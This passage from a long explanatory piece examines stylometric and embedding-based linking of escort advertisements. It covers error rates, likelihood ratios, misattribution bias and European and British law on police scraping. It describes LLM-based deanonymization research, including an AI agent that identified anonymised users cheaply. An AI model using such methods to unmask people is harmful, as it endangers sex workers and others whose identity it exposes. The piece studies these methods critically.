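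Saxena attributes the gap to unfamiliar combinations of text and picture in the other regions. In the South, the model had learned which texts and pictures went with which labels, while elsewhere it relied on subtler similarities. The way the group prepared its examples probably also raised the 0.98 score. An advertisement with one text and five photographs became five examples with the same text. Unless the group kept all five together when it divided the data, many of the test texts would have appeared word for word in the training data, beside different photographs. That would help to explain how two kinds of evidence that scored 0.65 and 0.63 separately could reach 0.98 together.

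Given the image scores, the photographs themselves are unlikely to explain so large a gain. An R-precision of 0.15 means that, on average, about 15% of the top results were correct. Advertisers tended to reuse their wording across regions but change their pictures, perhaps because they were advertising different people or trying to avoid detection. Searching with text and images together did slightly worse than searching with text alone. Photographs may still have helped during training, since the joint model's text embeddings outperformed those of the model trained only on text.

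Some of the same advertisers were active in the other regions, so those regions were only a partial test of how well the models handle new advertisers. Saxena therefore scored shared and new advertisers separately and found similar results. The text scores were 0.71 for shared advertisers and 0.72 for new ones in the West, 0.66 and 0.58 in the Northeast, and 0.50 and 0.63 in the Midwest. Both Midwest scores are lower than the 0.66 that the thesis reports for the whole region, so the two analyses must have used different comparisons or different ways of averaging. A buyer who relied on these figures would need to find out which. All the advertisements came from one website over five months, and how well the models would work on another site, or ten years later, has not been measured.

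### What the lines in a graph mean

Saxena used the text embeddings to draw graphs like those an investigator might see. Each graph starts from one advertisement, shown in red. The other points are the advertisements the search returned, and each line is labelled with a similarity score. In one version, the software draws only the five or ten closest results with a similarity of at least 0.5.

A score of 0.5 means that the two embeddings are 60 degrees apart. It does not mean that there is a 50% chance that the same advertiser posted both advertisements, or that half of the lines are right. A different model could give the same two advertisements 0.3 or 0.8, since each model arranges its embeddings differently. Saxena chose the 0.5 cut-off for a demonstration. Before using such a cut-off in an investigation, a police force would have to compare many pairs of advertisements that it knows to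 come from different advertisers and measure the false match rate, which is the share of those pairs that score above the cut-off and are wrongly called matches.

Even with a false-match rate of one in 10,000, a search through a million advertisements by other people would return about 100 false matches. Showing only the closest ten matches would shorten the list, but most of them might still be other people's advertisements.

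### Copied text, faces and rooms

Some software looks for copied wording instead of style. According to Freeman and colleagues, the InfoShield algorithm first finds the phrases that distinguish each advertisement. It weights them by TF-IDF, which multiplies how often a term occurs in one text by the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of texts in the archive and n is the number that contain the term. In an archive of 10,000 advertisements, the logarithm is about 0.7 for a phrase found in 5,000 of them and about 6.9 for a phrase found in ten. InfoShield then groups advertisements that share distinctive phrases into rough clusters, which it refines in a second stage. A later version, DeltaShield, handles advertisements as they arrive.

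Template matching would connect Mia's advertisement to the sixth one, which reuses her sentence under another name. An analyst can check the match by comparing the two texts, which is much harder with a similarity between embeddings. But template matching fails when an advertiser rewrites the text, which is partly why the Maastricht group turned to style. T-Net, a system from other researchers, builds on the clusters. It treats each cluster as a point in a new graph, records how many phone numbers and places it contains, and looks for clusters whose features resemble those expected of trafficking.

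Face recognition links pictures of the same advertised person, regardless of who placed the advertisements. Saxena tried four face-recognition models for linking advertisers and found them unsuitable, probably because one advertiser may post many people's faces. A correct face match will also connect two separate advertisers if a woman moves from one agency to another. More than half of the images in MATCHED show a face. For the rest, the software can use only the body, clothing and surroundings.

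Room recognition compares the furniture, carpet or wallpaper in a photograph with pictures of known hotel rooms to suggest where it was taken. A match links the advertisement to a place, or sometimes only to a hotel chain that furnishes all its rooms alike. Two advertisers who used the same hotel in different years could share a match without ever having met.

A program that adds all these matches to one graph should label each line by the type of match, such as a shared face, a shared carpet or a similar style. Without labels, the lines look the same even though they support different conclusions about Mia.

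### Sellers on hidden markets

The group's earlier work on hidden markets had better labels, because every seller there has an account name. *VendorLink* (Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues, 2023) used a main dataset of 272,696 advertisements from three markets, AlphaBay, Dream and the first Silk Road. The group merged accounts whose names differed only in capital letters. Its model then chose the right account from thousands of candidates with a macro-F1 of 0.90.

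Some sellers had conspicuous habits, such as writing only in capitals or starting new lines with rows of hyphens. A version of the model that ignored capital letters scored two to three points lower. But the model confused sellers who offered the same goods, such as two who advertised counterfeit banknotes in similar terms. It needed at least 20 advertisements from a seller to work well, so the researchers put all sellers with fewer into a class called "others".

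The model trained on the three larger markets did less well on new ones. Without further training, it classified 74% of advertisements correctly on two smaller markets, Valhalla and Berlusconi, even though it only had to label unfamiliar sellers as "others", not tell them apart. A model trained on the two smaller markets reached 90%. Some sellers had changed their style considerably from one market to another.

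To look for sellers with several accounts, Saxena and colleagues compared the embeddings of whole accounts. A seller who offers many kinds of goods writes varied advertisements, which lowers any average similarity. To correct for this, they doubled the similarity between two accounts and divided it by the sum of each account's similarity to itself. For example, if two accounts had a similarity of 0.6 to each other and self-similarities of 0.7 and 0.8, the adjusted score would be 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. An adjusted score of 0.8 between two drug-market accounts therefore cannot be compared directly with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between two escort advertisements.

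The search found 71 possible aliases in the three-market dataset with a similarity of 0.8 or more. "houseofdank" and "houseofdank2.0" scored 0.98. "fence" and "tinsel", whose names have nothing in common, also had very similar advertisements. "aussieimportpills" and "aussieimportpillsv2" scored −0.26 despite their similar names, and the group suggests that such accounts may be copycats trading on an established name. Only about 24% of the pairs with similar names scored 0.7 or higher. The group had no record of who ran the accounts, so it could not say how many of the suspected aliases or copycats were real. It advises readers to rely more on the order of the results than on the scores.

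Escort advertising lacks some of the features that made the hidden-market work possible. A drug seller needs a recognisable name to build a reputation, and usually keeps it for many sales. The Backpage advertisements had no account names, the advertised names were often invented, and one advertiser might present several people. The hidden-market results show that style can separate thousands of accounts when each has plenty of text and a reliable label, but they do not apply to an advertiser with three short advertisements and a new phone.

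### Linking accounts by what people disclose

Large language models can also compare what people write about. A person who mentions a former employer, a town and an unusual hobby may be easy to recognise in another account, even if they write there in a completely different style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary social media in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their system first summarises what an account reveals, including interests, personal details and sometimes writing style. It then uses embeddings to find similar accounts and a language model to choose among the closest. It also estimates its confidence in the match, and gives no answer if that confidence is too low.

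In one experiment, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 on the discussion site Hacker News. They could check the matches because these people had linked to LinkedIn from their Hacker News pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. With the cut-off set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. At the same precision, an older method based on listed attributes found 0.1% and ranking candidates by embeddings alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from also reading the closest candidates.

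The system matches more people when they reveal more. In a second experiment, it matched film fans across different Reddit communities using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A typical escort advertisement is short, the name, age and origin in it may be false, and the advertiser may be describing someone else. So the method would probably work better on a sex worker who keeps a long-running blog than on a trafficker who posts brief advertisements under changing names.

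In the LinkedIn experiment, every person had an account to find, and all of them had once linked it publicly. Real searches include people with no matching account, so precision depends on the base rate here as it does for flags. Lermen and colleagues give a formula:

precision = pT / (pT + pM + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of people searched for who have a matching account. Of those people, the system matches a share T to the right account and a share M to the wrong one. F is the share of people without a matching account for whom it still names one. With invented values of 45% for T, 0.4% for M and 0.5% for F, precision is about 99% if everyone searched for has a matching account, but about 47% if only one person in 100 does.

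Lermen and colleagues also estimated how well the system would work when matches were extremely rare, using Reddit accounts that they had split into an earlier and a later half. They report that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find about 9% of the users with matches at 90% precision. To do so, it would have to wrongly name an account for no more than about one in a million of the users without a match. The test included only about 5,000 such users, too few to measure so small an error rate. The 45.1% figure has much stronger support, but it applies to searches where the person is known to be in the archive.

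### Advertisements that a language model has rewritten

Writing style can link advertisements only if it remains in the published text. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, trained attribution models on people's original writing and tested them on new messages before and after an AI assistant rewrote them. With 50 bloggers to choose from, a specialised authorship model identified the writer of 81.5% of the original messages and 15% of those rewritten for clarity and professionalism. For workplace emails by 20 people, the figure fell from 71% to 19%.

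Correcting only grammar and spelling did much less damage. Asking the assistant to preserve the author's voice did not help much. Collecting more messages did not solve the problem either. In a test with 20 bloggers, eight original messages were enough to identify every writer, but accuracy on rewritten messages levelled off at about 50%. Commercial assistants from OpenAI and Google had similar effects to the small open model used in the main experiment.

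News articles were an exception. The same authorship model correctly attributed 71% of the originals and 70% of the rewritten versions, because each journalist covered a particular subject and rewriting did not change it. Results for escort advertisements would probably be closer to those for the blogs and emails, since nearly all the advertisements cover the same subject. A rewritten advertisement may still contain a distinctive price list or the name of a neighbourhood, but a competitor's advertisement can easily share such content.

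Investigators may not be able to tell which advertisements have been revised with an AI assistant. Malik and Awan warn that AI-text detectors may miss heavily rewritten messages. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how language models revise personal narratives, cites evidence that these detectors do worse on human writing that a model has revised.

The Backpage advertisements from 2015 and 2016 predate these assistants, so the Maastricht scores do not reflect their effect. Rewriting could hide an advertiser who used to be easy to follow. It could also create false links, because Malik and Awan found that rewritten texts by different authors became more alike. Two independent sex workers who ask the same assistant to polish their advertisements might appear to share a writer.

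## Why a similar style does not prove identity

Suppose a search by writing style matches Mia's advertisement to the profile of a woman in Cleveland whose name police already know. The match is evidence that one person wrote both texts. It is almost no help with other questions, such as whether the woman controls Mia's work and whether any such control amounts to trafficking.

### Other reasons why two advertisements look alike

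Anyone can copy a public advertisement. Someone new to sex work may take a paragraph from a profile that seems to do well, change the name and post it. An archive with posting times can show which version came first, but not who copied it. Templates can also make advertisements look alike without any copying. If a website supplies the headings and their order, thousands of its users will post advertisements with the same structure, and a model that uses layout to identify writers will pick up the site's format along with the writer's style. An analyst can test for this by checking whether advertisements known to be by other people on the site share the same feature.

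A style match can correctly show that one person wrote several advertisements and still lead to a wrong conclusion if that person was a paid writer or worked for an agency. One receptionist may write for thirty women who all work willingly, and a freelance writer's clients may never have met. Juola (2020), in *Authorship Studies and the Dark Side of Social Media Analytics*, gives a literary example. The fifteenth Oz book came out in 1921 under L. Frank Baum's name. A later researcher compared how often fifty common words occurred in it and concluded that Ruth Plumly Thompson, who continued the series, had written it, but his method could not show who received the royalties.

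People also share phones and accounts. Saxena and colleagues observe that several vendors on escort sites often post from a single account, while others open several accounts to avoid the police. Any program that relies on the phone number would count two friends who share a phone as one advertiser.

A trafficker may write an advertisement that shows a victim's photograph. If police correctly link the text to his other writing but assume that the woman pictured wrote it, his style becomes evidence against her. He may also imitate the way she writes. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) cites the case of Jamie Starbuck, who wrote messages in the name of his wife, Debbie. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, and he used even more. A program that treats every semicolon as additional evidence of her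 authorship could wrongly attribute such messages to her.

A victim may be forced to write the advertisements herself, sometimes for other women too. Attribution could then identify the writer correctly and lead police to someone who was acting under threats. Wording is a poor guide to duress because a frightened person can write the same cheerful paragraph as anyone else. Her messages, bank records and her own account of events are much more likely to reveal it.

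Language models are one more common source, since, as Malik and Awan found, their rewriting makes texts by different people more alike.

### Errors that might be hidden links

The phone numbers that label the Backpage advertisements show who used a phone, not who wrote the text, so they cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. When a model matches two advertisements with the same number, the match counts as a success even if two friends wrote them. A model that has learned an agency's house style is scored as fully correct when it treats all the agency's writers as one person. When one writer uses two unconnected numbers, a correct match between that writer's advertisements counts as an error.

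When Saxena and colleagues at Maastricht examined their model's mistakes, they found that it had confused the advertisers labelled 4310 and 742, who both used long rows of question marks and mentioned Japanese services. They suggest that the two labels may belong to the same entity, and they attribute most of the model's misclassifications to cases like this. They acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check this explanation.

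The same advertiser may be behind 4310 and 742, but there are more ordinary explanations for the similarity. Two businesses could both offer Japanese services, and a row of question marks often appears when a program fails to decode emoji or foreign characters. In that case, the scraping would have caused the likeness.

A larger problem is that researchers could explain away any number of errors this way. Suppose a model makes 1,000 matches and 120 of them contradict the labels. If the researchers treat all 120 as hidden links, precision rises from 88% to 100% without any new evidence. They could raise a much worse model's precision to 100% in the same way.

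Stylistic analysis cannot remove this circularity. The group compared two other advertisers, 11178 and 11189, and took their different grammar and vocabulary as a sign that they were separate, but one agency with two writers would show the same differences.

Information from outside the text, such as payment records, account logins or the files of closed cases, would settle whether the disputed matches share an operator. Investigators could take a random sample of these matches, mix it with pairs that the model had scored as unlike, and have someone who does not know the scores establish who ran each account. If the disputed pairs shared an operator no more often than the others, the hidden-link explanation would fail. Any such check would need lawful access to the records, which researchers seldom have.

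### How much a match adds

Forensic scientists measure the strength of a finding by comparing how probable it is under two rival hypotheses. The result is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | Hp) / P(E | Hd)

E is the finding, for example that the software classifies two texts as a match. Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect wrote the disputed text, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis that somebody else did. The likelihood ratio is P(E | Hp), the probability of the finding if Hp is true, divided by P(E | Hd), its probability if Hd is true. A ratio above 1 supports Hp, a ratio below 1 supports Hd, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

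Bayes' rule shows how the finding should change the odds that the suspect is the author:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × LR

Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* that the top of a likelihood ratio measures similarity and the bottom measures typicality, which is how common such a likeness is among other people who might have written the text. A ransom note that Juola discusses shows why typicality matters. It told the family to leave the money on the "devil strip", a term for the grass between pavement and road that people use only around Akron, Ohio. The phrase greatly narrowed the search among all Americans, but it would not have helped to distinguish between suspects who had all grown up in Akron.

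Cosine similarity has no such lower half, because it takes no account of how many other people's advertisements are just as close.

In an invented case, police have one text that they know a trafficker wrote. Their software matches 90% of pairs of texts by the same author (its hit rate) and 0.1% of pairs by different authors (its false match rate). The likelihood ratio of a match is therefore 0.9/0.001, or 900. The odds that the matched person is the trafficker also depend on how many other people could have written the text, so they are not necessarily 900 to 1.

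Police compare the text with the advertisements of 50,000 advertisers, one of whom is the author. Before the comparison, the odds that any particular advertiser is the author are 1 to 49,999. A match multiplies those odds by 900, which raises them to about 0.018 to 1, or a chance of 1.8%. A simple count gives the same answer. The software will wrongly match about 50 of the other 49,999 advertisers, and it has a 90% chance of matching the author.

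| Who is in the pool | False match rate | Likelihood ratio | Expected false matches | Chance that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 advertisers | 0.1% | 900 | 50 | 1.8% |
| 20 people, after independent evidence has narrowed the field | 0.1% | 900 | 0.02 | 98% |
| The same 20, if they all use one template | 10% | 9 | 1.9 | 32% |

The software is equally accurate in the top two rows. The results differ only because hotel bookings, payments or witnesses reduced 50,000 people to 20. In the bottom row, the template makes everybody's text look alike, so a match is only nine times more probable for the author than for anyone else in the group. Police who quoted the general rate of 0.1% here would overstate the evidence a hundredfold.

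The evidence used to narrow the list of candidates must also be independent of style. If detectives picked the 20 because their advertisements used similar phrases, and then also counted the stylistic match, they would be using the same similarity twice. An analyst also may not multiply the ratios for wording, punctuation and layout when all three come from one template, because, as Ghatpande and colleagues note, multiplication is valid only for independent findings.

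The table assumes that the author is in the pool. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the 32% falls to about 19%. If the police compared all 20 template users and exactly one matched, the 19 non-matches would raise the chance that this person was the author to about 81%, provided that the author was among the 20 and the comparisons were independent. A detective therefore needs to know how many people the software compared and how many it matched, but a printout of the best match usually shows neither.

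### Who is wrongly matched

A false match rate is an average, and some people are far more likely than others to be falsely matched. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025) measured this disparity in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*. They had five text-embedding models rank a large pool of candidates by similarity to one author's writing at a time, then counted how often each candidate appeared near the top.

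If the rankings were random, everyone would have the same chance of appearing among the first k names. With N candidates and Q searches, each person would be expected to appear E = kQ/N times, which the researchers round up to a whole number. Their Misattribution Unfairness Index adds up the appearances beyond that number:

MAUI = Σ max(0, c − E) / (k × (Q − E))

Here c is the number of times a candidate appeared, and the sum runs over all candidates. The index is 0 if no candidate appears more often than expected and 1 if the same k candidates head every list.

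The team used 111,396 candidates from Reddit, 9,000 bloggers and 20,000 writers of fan fiction. For the first ten places, the index ranged from 0.09 to 0.31 on Reddit and from 0.14 to 0.36 on the blogs. Small values are hard to interpret because even random rankings would score above 0, since someone expected to appear two or three times will sometimes appear six times by luck. But luck cannot explain the extremes. With SBERT, a general-purpose sentence model, one Reddit user appeared among the first ten names 39 times as often as expected. With LUAR, a model built for authorship, the worst-affected person in each pool appeared about ten to twelve times as often as expected.

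More accurate models were not necessarily fairer. On the blogs, LUAR put the right author among the first eight names in 97% of searches, the best result of the five models, but only SBERT was more unfair. Wegmann, the fairest model, found the right author in only 45% of searches. A police force that chose software by its hit rate alone would not know how evenly the errors were distributed.

The people most at risk of turning up in searches for someone else were those whose embeddings lay near the average, because a writer with an ordinary style is fairly close to everyone else. In escort advertising, this may apply to people who write standard advertisements in standard phrases, though the team did not test such texts. The Reddit writers whom the models found easily from their own texts had embeddings further from the average, so an ordinary writer may also be hard to find when the police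 are looking for her.

In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2026) studied who gets blamed when the true author is not among the suspects. They collected English comments by Reddit users who had stated their gender, native language or year of birth. The language data covered 411 people, 161 of them native speakers, and the gender data covered 6,982. They trained a classifier on about 5,000 words from each person and tested it on ten later comments, with 4, 8 or 16 suspects at a time.

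The study found no sign of bias as long as the true author was among the suspects. Accuracy was typically between about 70% and 90%, and the mix of groups in the suspect set had almost no effect on it. No group had a significantly higher rate of misclassified texts, but the study notes that a non-significant result does not prove that the rates are equal.

They then removed the true author, so every attribution had to be wrong. Texts by both women and men were now attributed more often to someone of the author's own gender than to someone of the other. The differences were statistically significant at all three sizes of suspect set. With 16 suspects, texts also tended to be attributed to someone of the same generation, but with four suspects this pattern was weak or absent. Non-native speakers' texts were disproportionately attributed to other non-native speakers, especially when those others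 all had the same first language. The results are mainly significance tests and plots of the distributions, so they establish the direction of the tendency more firmly than its size.

Police may not have the trafficker in their archive at all. If a migrant who writes English as a second language posted the advertisement, a system forced to choose someone from the archive could choose another migrant with the same first language. That person might live in the same city, which would look like confirmation. Wyss and Overdorf studied active Reddit users who had each written at least 6,280 words in English, most of whom wrote the language well. It is unknown how strong the effect is in short advertisements.

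Treating a shared background as extra evidence would be a mistake. Alipoormolabashi and colleagues argue that a suspect's membership of a group should not bring everyone else in it under scrutiny. The false match rate used in the likelihood ratio has to be estimated from people with backgrounds similar to the suspect's, since they are the most likely to match by accident.

### When text comparison can carry weight

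Writing style still has some value as evidence. Forensic linguists start from the idea that each person has an idiolect, a personal form of the language that shows in many small choices. Juola gives the example of a fork that may lie to, on or at the left of the plate. The meaning is the same, readers hardly notice the difference, and writers seem to choose without thinking. Computers can count such choices across long texts. These choices are more useful than words like "massage" or "downtown" because they have little to do with the subject.

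Juola's best-known case succeeded partly because other information had already narrowed the list of possible authors. In 2013 an anonymous Twitter user suggested that J.K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel published under another name. Juola compared the novel with her other books and with works by three other authors, using word lengths, common words, overall vocabulary and pairs of adjacent words. Rowling was so consistently the closest match that he thought it very unlikely that an untested author had written it, and she admitted writing it the next day. Juola had whole novels to compare and a specific name to check, but a search through 50,000 escort advertisers provides neither.

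Most authorship software produces a score, and turning scores into likelihood ratios requires calibration. Barlow and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. To calibrate authorship software, analysts run it on many pairs of texts whose authors they know and fit a formula that converts each score into a ratio. They then test the ratios on further pairs with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

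Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

On the log-likelihood-ratio cost, a perfect system would score 0, and one that always gave a likelihood ratio of 1 would score 1. A system that scores above 1 is misleading. The measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. A likelihood ratio of 900 receives a penalty of less than 0.002 if the two texts share an author, but almost 10 if they do not.

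Calibration matters even for software designed to produce likelihood ratios. In *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, Nini, Halvani and Graner (2024) introduced LambdaG, which estimates how probable a text is under the suspect's grammar compared with the grammar of a reference population. It replaces most content words with grammatical labels, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". They report that it outperformed seven other methods across twelve datasets. However, its raw scores greatly exaggerate the evidence. The scores are logarithms of likelihood ratios, so a score of 4 should mean 10,000 to 1, but many scores lay between 50 and 100. Barlow and colleagues think this happens because LambdaG counts each recurrence of a habit as new evidence. One of their corrections multiplies the score by the share of words that occur only once. It did better than standard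 calibration in about 45% of tests, although they cannot yet explain mathematically why it works so well.

Ghatpande and colleagues show what calibrated comparison can achieve with fairly short texts. They took two posts of about 1,000 characters from each of 2,287 Japanese bloggers and combined several systems, some based on features such as comma use and others on embeddings. The best combination had an error score of 0.325, of which only 0.033 came from poor calibration. At the cut-off where the two error rates were equal, it misclassified about 9% of same-author pairs and 9% of different-author pairs.

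Pairs by the same author typically received a likelihood ratio of about 77 (averaged on the logarithmic scale). In the invented case, a ratio of 77 would give a suspect in a pool of 20 about an 80% probability of being the author, but a suspect in a pool of 50,000 only 0.15%. The strongest misleading result was a ratio of about 65 for a pair by different authors. One same-author pair received a ratio of 10²⁸, which the paper calls implausibly large and treats as a sign of instability. A system that is well calibrated on average can therefore still produce individual ratios that no expert should present.

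Such results support using text comparison as evidence only if the tests resemble the case. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* requires a validation study to reflect the conditions of the case and use relevant data. Its experiments paired texts on different subjects, such as beauty products and films, and compared tests that reproduced the case's mismatch in subject with tests that did not. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, similarly wants linguists to validate their procedure for the question in a case, not only a general system. A low error rate on blogs is therefore a weak reason to trust the same program on escort advertisements. Ainsworth and Juola (2019), in *Who Wrote This?*, defend authorship analysis as a model for other forensic sciences, but they too hold that reliability depends on tests of validity and measured error rates.

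For Mia's advertisement, the relevant reference texts would be other people's advertisements from the same kind of site, city and period, including some by people who share her template, first language or writing assistant. Barlow and colleagues note that there is no settled threshold for how similar the reference texts must be, so experts can disagree, and that different ways of pairing the texts produce systematically different ratios. The collection must also be large. When they calibrated LambdaG with only 40 or 60 pairs, some results were worse than no evidence.

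The amount of text is the hardest condition to meet. In the same study, calibrated results on office emails were nearly perfect in some tests where the known writing was 3,500 words or longer. With about 100 words of known text messages, every method was close to useless, with a cost above 0.9. Results improved noticeably once each side of the comparison had about 200 words. Saxena and colleagues found that a typical hidden-market advertisement has only 40 to 100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many escort advertisements are also short.

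An expert could combine several advertisements to get enough text, but would first have to know that one person wrote them all. If only a shared phone number links the advertisements, and two women were using that phone, the expert would be comparing Mia's advertisement with a mixture of both women's styles.

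## When police may collect public advertisements in bulk

Software can flag or link an advertisement only after someone has copied it. The best argument for letting police copy advertisements freely is that advertisers publish them for strangers to read. A detective who opens Mia's advertisement sees what any prospective client sees, without breaking into anything or tricking anyone into revealing a secret. It would be strange if a trafficker's customers could look at the page but police could not. Collecting pages in bulk does not obviously weaken the argument, because an officer who may read one page may read a second, and a program that reads the next 60,000 is doing the same thing faster.

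The argument is strongest against the advertiser and weaker against Mia if someone else posted her photograph, because a trafficker cannot give up her privacy for her. It also depends on the assumption that a collection reveals no more than its separate pages do, and most of the legal disagreement is about whether that is true.

### What a collection reveals

Suppose Mia is an independent sex worker. Her current page gives a working name, a price and a city. Three years of saved pages, sorted by phone number and face, could show when she started, where she travelled and which months she stopped, as well as an early photograph she replaced because it showed her whole face. Her clients cannot see that history because most of the pages are no longer online.

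American lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the privacy people have when public information about them is scattered and hard to gather. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989 in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, after journalists asked the FBI for a man's criminal record. Much of the record was already public in various courthouses, but the Court held that a computerised summary threatened his privacy in a way that scattered files did not. The ruling concerned a freedom of information statute and did not address police powers.

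This kind of obscurity lasts only while searching is expensive. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web access the profiles of 338 Hacker News users, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly named 226 of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost one to four dollars. These users, like the people in the group's LinkedIn experiment, were easier to find than most, but trying to identify a sex worker has also become cheaper.

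Helen Nissenbaum, an American philosopher of technology, offers one account of what goes wrong. Her theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, holds that every setting has norms about how information should move, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks them. She rejects a simple division between private and public information. She describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Mia's advertisement carries information about her from an advertiser to possible clients, so that they can arrange a booking while the page is up. When a police program copies the advertisement, the words stay the same, but the recipient, purpose and lifespan all change.

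Deciding whose norms count is difficult under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Officers read escort advertisements by hand long before anyone automated the work, so advertisers could expect police to see them. The theory also risks favouring whatever people already do. Nissenbaum answers that a new flow of information may be justified if it serves important values better than the old one, and finding captives clearly could. But the theory then only identifies the change that needs justifying, and someone still has to weigh its benefits against its harms. Where a trafficker posted the advertisement, the original flow was already a violation, and the victim may want the police to read it.

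According to the "mosaic" argument, many observations that are harmless individually can together reveal something that none reveals alone. A US appeals court adopted this argument in 2010 in *United States v. Maynard*, a case in which police had tracked a man's car by GPS for four weeks. The judges observed that one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a trip to a baby shop a few weeks later changes what an observer can infer.

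Comparing public advertisements can reveal facts that no single page contains. The 62,900 advertisements in the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's research form nearly two billion possible pairs, and a match between any two of them is such a fact. Sceptics overlook these comparisons when they argue that a collection of pages cannot be private if no single page is.

The law professor Orin Kerr raised a better objection in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Courts would have to decide how much observation is too much and which methods to add together. An officer who saves Mia's pages one at a time would not know which page had completed the mosaic. A rule can avoid this problem by regulating a method, such as building a searchable archive, instead of limiting the number of pages. European human rights law takes roughly that approach.

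### How Article 8 reaches public information

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. A public authority may interfere only if it acts in accordance with the law, pursues a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and does no more than is necessary in a democratic society.

In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the Romanian government made an argument similar to the one for free collection. Its intelligence service held a file on Aurel Rotaru's studies, political activities and criminal record, some of it more than fifty years old. The government argued that he had waived his anonymity by going into politics and publishing pamphlets. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, holding that public information can fall within private life once the authorities systematically collect it and store it in files. The file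 also recorded that Rotaru had belonged to a fascist movement, but a Romanian court found that the member was probably another man of the same name. A false link between two advertisers could likewise lead police to attribute one person's activities to another.

The Court repeated the principle in *Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v Sweden* (2006), where five people challenged what the Swedish security police held on them, and applied it even to the parts of their files that were already public. According to the Human Rights Guide's summary of the case, the Court accepted continued storage for the first applicant, who had received a bomb threat in 1990, but found it unjustified for the other four. One of the four had entries from 1963 to 1975, mostly about peace campaigning and other politics.

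The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between looking and recording. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it noted that watching people in a public place with a camera that stores nothing does not in itself interfere with their private life, but that questions of private life can arise once a systematic or permanent record exists. A person's reasonable expectation of privacy is relevant but not decisive. By analogy, a program that saves Mia's page to a police archive probably interferes with her private life, even though a detective who reads the page without saving it probably does not.

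To be "in accordance with the law", a police power must rest on a rule that people can read and that is precise enough for them to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, how it might affect them. A statute that merely lets police fight crime is not enough. Romanian law allowed the intelligence service to gather and archive information affecting national security. It did not define what kinds of information the service could record, about whom, in what circumstances or by what procedure. It also set no limit on how old the information could be or how long the service could keep it, and provided no supervision. The Court found a violation because of these gaps alone, without deciding whether the interference was necessary.

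To meet this standard for scraping, a police force would need to publish rules on which sites it copies and why, whose pages it keeps, who may search them, when it deletes them and who checks that the rules are followed. A contract with a software company cannot replace these rules, since the public usually cannot read it.

It is less clear how detailed the rules must be. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), British police kept dozens of records on an elderly man who attended demonstrations, some of them organised by a group known for violence. The police relied on general common-law powers and a loose definition of "domestic extremism". The Court expressed concern about that legal basis but did not decide whether it was adequate. Two of the judges thought the Court should have decided, and considered the basis about as vague as one could be.

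*Catt* also contains the passage that most helps police who want to scrape advertisements. The Court accepted that intelligence officers have to collect information before they can judge its value, and that collecting the records had been justified even though nobody suspected Mr Catt himself of violence. It objected to keeping them with no definite time limit and no effective review. But Mr Catt had repeatedly and publicly aligned himself with a violent group, whereas a sex worker does not align herself with traffickers by advertising on the same website. The passage therefore supports bulk collection of advertisements less strongly than it supports collecting records like his.

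Collecting public images is more intrusive when police also match faces. Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, took screenshots and identified him within two days, and a court later fined him the equivalent of about 283 euros. Russian law did not require police to record their use of facial recognition, and the government never directly answered the claim that they had used it. The European Court of Human Rights inferred that they had. It said the technique was particularly intrusive and needed strong justification, and found none for using it against a peaceful protester who had broken only a notification rule.

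*Glukhin* does not forbid searching escort advertisements for a missing child's face, because the Court considers how serious the offence is, and trafficking is far more serious than Glukhin's offence. But the judgment does show that police have no general permission to run a picture through a face-recognition system just because it came from a public source. The Court also gave extra protection to the images because they revealed Glukhin's political opinions. Information about a person's sex life is similarly sensitive under the data protection rules that apply once police hold it.

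### Britain's rules on surveillance online

In the United Kingdom, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 governs "directed surveillance". In outline, police need to consider seeking authorisation when they watch covertly, for a specific investigation or operation, in a way that is likely to obtain private information about someone. Immediate responses to events are exempt. A superintendent normally decides without a judge, and must believe that the surveillance is proportionate and necessary on a ground such as preventing or detecting crime. A written authorisation lasts three months, and the superintendent can renew it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the system.

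The Home Office's 2018 code of practice applies these tests to the internet. Under the code, people who post on sites meant for a wide audience have less expectation of privacy, but they still have some because they did not publish the material for covert investigation. An officer who looks briefly at a site to see whether it is of interest is unlikely to need an authorisation. Police should consider getting one once they systematically collect and record information about a particular person or group. Online surveillance can be covert even if the officer does nothing to hide it, because the people being watched have no reason to know about it.

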